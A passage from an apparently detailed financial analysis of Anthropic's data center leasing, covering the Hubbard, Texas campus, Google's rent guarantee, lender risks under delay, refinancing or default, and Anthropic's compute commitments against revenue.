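Anthropic also takes on obligations that a cloud customer can usually avoid. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of another data center company's contract to buy power, a role like Google's at Hubbard. It has also agreed to follow Governor Abbott's guidelines for data centers in Texas, which include paying for electrical infrastructure and reusing water, according to Axios' *Anthropic considers Texas data center expansion*.

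The SpaceX deals are easier to exit if demand falls, but Anthropic pays more for that flexibility. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under longer contracts. The timing suggests that SpaceX is partly filling a gap until sites like Hubbard open. If demand weakened in 2028, Anthropic could drop the SpaceX capacity first and keep paying for Hubbard, which is probably much harder to leave.

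### From one partner to many landlords

Anthropic used to get its computing power almost entirely from cloud companies. Its $50 billion plan of November 2025 was the first large build-out it took on directly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). Fluidstack (2025) said it would build custom sites in New York and Texas, with more to follow. But Anthropic still relied on one partner to find buildings and run the equipment.

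In March 2026 the Financial Times reported the Hubbard lease, which had no such partner. By June, The Information had reported that Anthropic wanted to lease and operate its own data centers and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for a combined capacity of more than 1 GW, according to Austin Globe.

Hubbard was probably not one of the dozen agreements. If the twelve add up to little more than 1 GW, they average less than 90 MW each, and Hubbard alone would account for at least half the total. However, "more than" could mean much more than 1 GW, and the March report had already described the Hubbard lease as signed.

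Some preliminary agreements may have become later leases. TeraWulf announced its Kentucky lease on July 6. Riot announced the Rockdale lease on August 10 without naming the tenant, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). With Hubbard at 500 MW, the three sites alone would total about 1.1 GW.

On the day of the Riot announcement, Anthropic also agreed with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, to set up Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic had not yet chosen the sites, but Macquarie (2026) said the first would mainly be in the United States. According to *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* (Dina, 2026), the two investors will own Theseus and provide most of the equity for each project. They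 gave no specific locations, capacity or budget.

Theseus could avoid the problem Nexus had at Hubbard of raising money in stages during construction. Large investors that have agreed in advance to fund several sites can spend on land and equipment sooner. They may still need a guarantee to borrow cheaply, because the tenant is the same.

### What the share-sale filing adds

Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started as of the end of June 2026, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub's report on the company's October 2026 filing. In those six months it spent only $482 million on property and equipment.

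The gap is so wide because developers and chip owners pay for the assets first, and Anthropic pays them back through rent. Under US accounting rules, a lease generally appears as a debt on the tenant's balance sheet only once the tenant can use the property. The $482 million also covers only six months of spending, while the lease total includes payments that may be due 20 years from now. Even if spread equally over 20 years, though, the leases would cost $16 billion a year, about 17 times what Anthropic was spending on property and equipment.

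Much of the $321.4 billion total may be for chips. A confidential draft of the filing listed about $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, published by KSL. If the total includes all of these leases, about $160 billion is left for buildings and everything else.

Hubbard should be in the $321.4 billion total if Anthropic signed binding leases by the end of June, as the March report implies. The leases in the total start between 2026 and 2028, which fits the first two buildings. A fourth building that opened in 2029 would fit only if its lease began before it was ready. At the Kentucky rate, 20 years of rent at Hubbard would be about $24 billion for 500 MW (7% of the total) or $43 billion for 900 MW (13%).

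No known account of the filing breaks the leases down by site, so this is an estimate. If the parties signed the final leases in July or August, Hubbard would instead be part of the roughly $245 billion in obligations that Anthropic added after June. The Kentucky and Rockdale leases came too late to be included in the June figure.

The filing also supports the reports about Google's role, though only in general terms. Anthropic disclosed that some of its cloud providers and chip partners had provided money or credit support for part of its build-out, according to Global Data Center Hub. Google is both, and a guarantee like the one reported at Hubbard is a form of credit support.

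Anthropic's total commitments are much larger than its leases. They had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, including cloud computing purchases, and Anthropic expects about half to fall due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Reuters reported $518 billion in September, but that figure covered only six partners, so the difference doesn't show how much Anthropic signed between September and November.

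### The main sites and contracts

In the table, "press" means that news reports are the source for the deal or for Anthropic's part in it. A dash means no figure is known. The values aren't directly comparable because some contracts include chips and others cover only a building.

| Site or contract | Owner or supplier | Capacity | Chips | Start | Reported value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
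| Hubbard, Texas | Nexus | 500 to 900 MW | TPUs | October 2027 | Rent unpublished | Signed (press) |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | TeraWulf | 401 MW | – | Second half of 2027 | $19 billion | Signed |
| Rockdale, Texas | Riot | 191 MW | – | In phases, by about mid-2028 | $9.1 billion | Signed (press) |
| Theseus sites | Macquarie funds and GIC | – | – | – | – | Partnership agreed, no sites named |
| Nueces County, Texas | Hut 8, through Lambda | About 350 MW | Nvidia | – | $35 billion | Signed (press) |
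| Monarch, West Virginia | Nscale | About 460 MW | Nvidia | – | $45 billion | Signed (press) |
| Norway | Volta | 133 MW | Nvidia | – | $10 billion | Signed (press) |
| SpaceX clusters | SpaceX | – | Nvidia | 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion | Signed |
| Google cloud | Google | – | TPUs | April 2026 | At least $121.3 billion | Signed |
| Amazon cloud | Amazon | Up to 5,000 MW | Trainium | May 2026 | At least $110.0 billion | Signed |
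| Cedar Creek, Texas | – | 710 MW gas plant | – | – | – | In talks |
| Stream sites | Stream Data Centers | Up to 1,000 MW | – | – | – | In talks |

The 5 GW figure for Amazon comes from Smalera. Trainium is Amazon's AI chip. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, some of it from Google, but leaves that estimate out of its table of commitments.

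The table doesn't include SpaceX's capacity, but it can be roughly estimated from the price. At $16 million per megawatt a year, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 2.3 GW. The true capacity is probably lower, since Anthropic pays more for short commitments. Even so, SpaceX may be supplying more computing power by the end of 2026 than Hubbard will when its first phase is complete.

The talks about Cedar Creek suggest that Anthropic is willing to repeat part of the Hubbard model. Axios reports that the planned campus there would cover 2,842 acres, almost the same area as Hubbard, and would also have its own gas plant. Residents object that homes, schools and childcare facilities surround the site.

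### Hubbard's share

Hubbard's share of the roughly 15 GW that Anthropic has committed to rent or lease depends on which capacity figure goes into the calculation:

| Figure used for Hubbard | Capacity | Share of 15 GW |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, as reported in March | 500 MW | 3.3% |
| Power reaching the computers, estimated | 900 MW | 6.0% |
| Power the site draws, estimated | 1,100 MW | 7.3% |
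| Gas plant's generating capacity | 1,600 MW | 10.7% |

The best estimate is that Hubbard makes up 6% or 7% of the 15 GW total. The 500 MW figure probably describes an older plan, and the gas plant's capacity includes spare engines, so neither is a good basis for the estimate. The share is about 7% if the 15 GW counts all the power the sites draw and 6% if it counts only the power that reaches the computers, which Parekh does not specify. The 900 MW figure behind the 6% may be a little high. The Louisiana campus draws 330 MW to deliver 245 MW of usable computing, and at that ratio a site drawing 1,100 MW would deliver about 815 MW, or 5.4% of the total.

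The possible 7.7 GW expansion doesn't belong in this comparison because there is no sign that Anthropic has agreed to lease it. The expansion would equal about half of Anthropic's current commitments.

Hubbard's share will also be smaller at first. If the 900 MW estimate is right, the campus has four equal buildings, and only two are ready in early 2028, those two would supply about 450 MW, or about 3% of the 15 GW.

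Hubbard is much more important among Anthropic's direct leases with a known capacity. It would make up 46% of the combined capacity of Hubbard, Hawesville and Rockdale if it supplies 500 MW, and 60% if it supplies 900 MW. Its actual share is probably lower, because Anthropic may have other, unreported direct leases. Still, a problem at Hubbard would set back Anthropic's plan to lease its own buildings much more than its computing supply as a whole.

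Measured AI, a newsletter about data center construction, projects that Anthropic's capacity will grow from 5 GW in 2026 to more than 15 GW in 2028, according to Parekh. If that growth takes two years, it averages about 420 MW a month. Hubbard's entire 900 MW first phase would provide a little over two months of that growth.

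## Who loses if the campus is late or Anthropic cannot pay?

If the campus opens late, Nexus's owners lose money first, followed by Eagle Point and the other HoldCo lenders, because Google's guarantee probably won't have started. If Anthropic stops paying after the campus opens, Google bears most of the loss. The banks are therefore better protected against a default by Anthropic than against construction problems or a lack of buyers for the bonds that would replace their loan.

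| What goes wrong | Does Google's guarantee pay? | Who loses first | Unpublished terms that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campus opens late | Probably not | Nexus's owners, then the HoldCo lenders | When Anthropic can walk away, and who pays for overruns |
| Nexus can't replace the bridge loan on good terms | No | Nexus's owners, then the HoldCo lenders | When the loan comes due, and any cap on its interest rate |
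| Anthropic stops paying after the opening | Yes | Google | How much of the rent Google covers, and for how long |
| The site is worth little when the lease ends | No | The owners, including Google if it takes its 20% | The length of the lease, and how much debt is left by then |

The table applies if Google has guaranteed Anthropic's rent and power payments, which is the best-supported account, and if the senior lenders get paid before the HoldCo lenders and the owners.

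### If the campus opens late

A delay doesn't trigger a rent guarantee if no rent is due yet. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's campus in New York, Fluidstack starts paying rent on each lease when the building is complete, and Google's guarantee takes effect only when that lease begins, according to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025). *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports the same limit at Hubbard.

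Google's support at Hubbard may start building by building. At Lake Mariner, each lease has its own guarantee with its own start date. If Hubbard's four leases follow that pattern, a late fourth building would leave the guarantees on the other three in force.

Nexus owes interest whether or not the campus is open. If Nexus had borrowed the full $15 billion, interest would come to about $100 million a month at the illustrative rates used earlier (7% on that debt and 12% on the HoldCo loan). Once any money set aside for interest runs out, the owners have to find more. A year's delay to the whole campus would cost about $1.2 billion in interest, possibly more than the owners have invested so far. A 10% overrun on $16 billion of spending would add $1.6 billion, more than the whole HoldCo loan.

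If the owners couldn't pay, the banks would have to choose between lending more and taking over a half-built campus. They would probably lend more, because an unfinished data center earns nothing. But they would want the new loan repaid before the HoldCo loan, so Eagle Point would have more debt ahead of it. The builders may share the loss if they agreed to a fixed price or to penalties for finishing late, but Nexus has not published its construction contracts.

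If the campus is late, Anthropic could lose more than any of the lenders. It would owe no rent until the campus was delivered, but it would have to find computing capacity elsewhere or turn customers away. Replacing 900 MW with clusters at Nscale's price would cost $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion a year more than a direct lease, by the earlier estimate. Leases often give a tenant some compensation for late delivery, but rarely that much.

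The banks' worst outcome is a delay so long that Anthropic can leave. *Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has a similar right at Nscale's campus in West Virginia, where it can walk away if Nscale's financing is not in place by a set deadline. Nexus already has its financing, so a financing deadline would no longer matter at Hubbard, but a deadline for finishing the buildings would. If Anthropic left before a building opened, the banks would lose the tenant, and the guarantee would not yet have started.

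A late power plant could have the same effect as a late building. A developer that relies on the grid can often argue that a utility's delay is not its fault. Nexus is responsible for both the buildings and the plant, so it may not have that excuse. BTW Media asks who pays if the power arrives before the data halls, or if the halls are ready before the chips. At Lake Mariner, rent depends on whether the building is complete, not on whether the tenant has its chips. If the same rule applies at Hubbard and Broadcom delivers the chips late, Anthropic would pay rent on empty halls, and Google's guarantee would already apply.

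Google pays nothing under the guarantee during a delay, though it would sell fewer TPUs and its share of the project would lose value. At Lake Mariner, Google had to pledge its TeraWulf stock warrants to the construction lenders until its guarantee took effect. The lenders at Hubbard may have asked for a similar pledge of Google's 20% stake. Such a pledge would be weak protection, because the stake would be worth little if the campus were unfinished, which is when the lenders would need it.

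### If Nexus can't replace the bridge loan

Google's guarantee covers rent and power bills, but the $14 billion bridge loan comes due all at once. Even if Anthropic pays every bill on time, Nexus could default if it can't borrow enough to repay the banks.

Morgan Stanley's loan to Core Scientific was for one year. A loan of the same length to Nexus from August 2026 would come due about two months before the first building is finished, when bond buyers would still be taking on all the construction risk. A three-year loan would give Nexus until August 2029, when most or all of the campus should be open and the guarantee should be in force.

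A higher interest rate would hurt the owners first. The table below shows how much would be left each year for the HoldCo lenders and the owners after interest on $15 billion of senior debt. It uses the $1.6 billion rent from earlier examples and the $2.1 billion Anthropic would pay at its Kentucky lease rate. In both cases, running costs are $200 million.

| Interest rate on senior debt | Senior interest | Left over if rent is $1.6 billion | Left over if rent is $2.1 billion |
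|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $1,050 million | $350 million | $850 million |
| 8% | $1,200 million | $200 million | $700 million |
| 9% | $1,350 million | $50 million | $550 million |
| 10% | $1,500 million | $100 million short | $400 million |

The HoldCo lenders are owed $156 million a year in this example. With the lower rent, they start to lose interest payments if the interest rate reaches about 8.3%, and the senior lenders do at about 9.3%. With the higher rent, everyone gets paid even at 10%. So the danger from a bad bond market depends largely on the rent, which nobody has published.

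The banks could lose money even if Nexus never defaulted. Banks that arrange a bridge loan sometimes promise the borrower a maximum interest rate on the debt that replaces it. If investors want a higher rate, the banks have to sell the debt at a discount. Selling $14 billion of debt at 95 cents on the dollar would cost them $700 million. Without such a promise, Nexus would pay the higher rate. If no investors would buy the debt, the banks would probably extend the loan and charge more for it.

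This risk grew in the fall of 2026, just when Octus' source had expected the refinancing. In September, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) reported that trouble at Oracle had revived worries about data center debt. High-yield bonds from data center developers then fell when Gina Hinojosa called for an immediate moratorium in Texas, according to *Moratoire texan sur l’IA fait chuter les junk bonds des data centers* (Nacer, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Her proposal would reportedly exempt Hubbard, but Nexus would still have to pay more to borrow if investors became wary of Texas data centers in general.

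Banks and loan investors were tightening terms for AI borrowers even when large technology companies guaranteed repayment, and developers were shelving bond sales, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (November 2026), an AI-assisted summary of Reuters reporting. If that is right, Google's backing may save Nexus less on borrowing than the bond sales of April and June suggested.

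Anthropic is least at risk from a failed refinancing. The banks could take over the project company, but they would want to keep a paying tenant. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's agreements protect its right to stay if a company higher up the chain of leases defaults. Anthropic probably has similar protection at Hubbard.

### If Anthropic stops paying

Who bears the loss depends on whether the campus is open. If Anthropic went bankrupt in mid-2027, before the first building was complete, the banks would probably have no guarantee to call on, only a claim on an unfinished campus designed for Anthropic. Google might choose to take over the site, but if the terms match those at Lake Mariner, it would not have to.

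After the campus opens, the Lake Mariner agreement is the best guide to what Google would owe. Under TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), Google must generally take over the lease if Fluidstack defaults on its rent or becomes insolvent. Google can instead pay a termination fee and let the landlord end the lease if the default comes after the first six years, or if Fluidstack has installed too little equipment to use half of the building's agreed power capacity.

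These limits protect the lenders when they are owed the most. If Hubbard had the same terms and Anthropic defaulted in year three with its chips in place, Google would become the tenant and pay the full rent, and even the HoldCo lenders would get their interest. But the agreement lets Google end a lease it has taken over, so Google might not stay for the full term.

The termination fee would divide the losses differently. It has a maximum that depends on the date, and Google pays it into an account agreed with the lenders. In return, Google receives a share of the company that owns the building:

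Google's share = termination fee ÷ total cost of developing the building

Suppose the Hubbard campus cost $17 billion to develop, the banks were still owed $12 billion, and Google paid a $12 billion fee. The banks would be repaid in full, and Google would own about 71% of an empty campus with no senior debt. Nexus's holding company, which owes the $1.3 billion HoldCo loan, would own the other 29%. If the campus was then worth $8 billion, the holding company's share would be worth about $2.4 billion, enough to repay the HoldCo lenders. If the campus was worth $4 billion, the lenders would get about $1.2 billion and Nexus's owners would get nothing.

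Google would lose about $6.4 billion in the first case and $9.2 billion in the second, not counting any loss on its Anthropic shares or lost chip sales. The example leaves out the 20% stake that Google is reportedly getting at Hubbard in advance, which may replace this formula or add to it.

Google doesn't pay immediately after a default. At Lake Mariner, it has 30 days to verify the default, the landlord then has up to 45 days to send an invoice for the fee, and Google has 15 days to pay. The whole process could take three months, during which Nexus would owe about $260 million of interest on $15 billion of debt at 7%. Lenders often require a cash reserve to cover such delays.

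If Google takes over Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner, it must pay the overdue rent but isn't responsible for other obligations Fluidstack had already failed to meet. If the Hubbard agreement is similar, Nexus could have to repair any damage Anthropic had caused before a takeover.

Anthropic might keep paying for Hubbard even in bankruptcy. US law allows a bankrupt company to keep a lease if it pays what is overdue and shows that it will make future payments. Anthropic would want to drop its most expensive computing first, and a direct lease with the chips already installed is probably among its cheapest.

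### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). The loss was about 3% of revenue, so Anthropic was close to covering its costs, but its future bills are a bigger concern.

Fortune put the company's commitments at about $895 billion, and an amended filing on November 10 raised the figure to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes reports when the payments are due, so they can be compared with revenue, which would be $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

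| Period | Commitments | Average per year | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | 104% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | 172% |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | 44% |

The last row doesn't mean that Anthropic's costs will fall in the 2030s, because it will presumably sign new contracts by then.

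On a cautious reading, Anthropic has committed to spend more than its customers have committed to pay. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June the company had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, less than a sixth of what it must spend in the 12 months from October. If revenue stopped growing, a year's sales wouldn't cover the year's commitments, let alone salaries. Revenue growth has already slowed from about 144% in one quarter to about 47% in the next, and Anthropic told investors, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time."

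Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, but Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026 give a lower ratio. Kahn reports costs of $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for the computing and infrastructure used to develop future models, a total of $12.1 billion. Revenue was $16.28 billion, or about $1.35 for each dollar of these costs. The company's ratio must leave out some of this spending or cover a different period.

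On an optimistic reading, growth could slow a lot before Anthropic had trouble paying. If revenue rose by only 10% a quarter, the 12 months from October would bring in about $87 billion, and revenue would reach an annual rate of $117 billion in about a year and a half. Anthropic also went public in November with an offering of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If most of that money went to the company, it could pay the whole year's commitments without using its revenue.

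Anthropic can also cancel some of its spending commitments. Kahn counts at least $389.9 billion promised to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. The minimums for the first three total $276.2 billion, which leaves about $114 billion for SpaceX. Anthropic can cancel the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, with growth he expected to be worse only about one time in ten. The policy was sensible, but he described it before Anthropic signed most of its current leases. It also leaves a substantial chance of trouble for lenders who need 15 or 20 years of rent.

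The case that Anthropic can pay is more convincing for the next year or two than for late 2027 to 2030, when its average yearly commitments are well above its current revenue. This timing is fairly good for the banks financing the Hubbard campus, because most of the campus should be open by then and Google's guarantee should be in force. Until then, the banks' larger worries are construction and refinancing.

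### When the lease ends

Google can guarantee rent only until a lease expires, and nobody has published how long the Hubbard leases run. Anthropic's direct lease in Kentucky runs for 20 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026), while Fluidstack's leases at Lake Mariner run for 10.

If Nexus has repaid its debts by then, only the owners lose if the site's value falls. Whether it can repay depends on the rent. Repaying $15 billion over 15 years at 7% takes about $1.65 billion a year. With annual rent of $2.1 billion and running costs of $200 million, the project would have $1.9 billion a year available, so it could repay the loan and still pay the HoldCo interest. With annual rent of $1.6 billion, it would have only $1.4 billion. Even if all of that went to the senior lenders, they would be owed about $6.2 billion after 15 years.

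If the campus then sold for $4 billion, the senior lenders would lose $2.2 billion, and the owners and any remaining HoldCo lenders would get nothing. The senior lenders would probably try to prevent this by requiring faster repayment while the guarantee lasts, which would leave less for the HoldCo lenders and the owners in the meantime.

The site could keep its value if land with its own power is still scarce in the 2040s. But the engines would be old, the cooling might not suit new chips, and a plant without a grid connection couldn't sell its power elsewhere. If the site lost value, Hill County would also lose property tax revenue.

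A guarantor can cover some of this risk. Dina reports that Nvidia is in talks to give Nscale a residual value guarantee, which protects the value of a building. If Nscale missed its construction payments, Nvidia would temporarily take control of the site and help look for a buyer and a tenant. That would cover part of the kind of construction risk that Google has apparently left to the lenders at Hubbard. But missed construction payments would reportedly trigger the guarantee, so it might not help if a building lost value at the end of a lease.

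Some data centers have customer contracts that end before their debt does. CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion in August 2026 for about five years against customer contracts that average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). Hubbard probably has the opposite problem, because five-year bonds would come due several times during a 15- or 20-year lease. Each time, new lenders would have fewer years of guaranteed rent to rely on.

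### A few companies behind a lot of debt

Morgan Stanley's strategists expected large cloud companies to spend about $3 trillion on data centers through 2028 and to cover only about half of that with their own cash, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune warned that the resulting surge in lending might leave banks overexposed to a small group of companies. White & Case wrote in 2026 that bond buyers are in effect judging the tenant's credit. It also cited a Morgan Stanley estimate of $40 billion to $50 billion in near-term demand for data center financing. Hubbard's $15 billion would be about a third of that.

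Global Data Center Hub, in an analysis relayed by Colliander, argues that the banks at Hubbard are lending against Google's finances, and that Anthropic's credit matters only because a default would trigger Google's guarantee. That is mostly right once the campus is open. During construction, the banks depend on Nexus, which has never finished a data center. After the opening, they rely on Google, which also guarantees many other projects, several of which also serve Anthropic. A bank that lent to five of these campuses, with a different building securing each loan, might still depend on the same two companies for repayment.

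Eagle Point's exposure differs from the banks' because it is much smaller than they are. The HoldCo loan is about $1.3 billion, or about 9% of the $14 billion that Eagle Point manages, according to TNW. Eagle Point's exposure is at most 9%, because it is the largest of several investors and has not published its share. If it holds half the loan, its exposure is about $650 million, or 4.6%.

Most of that money belongs to Eagle Point's clients, so they would bear most of any loss. Each client's loss would depend on which funds hold the loan. If a $2 billion fund held $300 million of it, a complete loss would cost that fund's investors 15% of their money, even though Eagle Point as a whole would lose only about 2% of the assets it manages.
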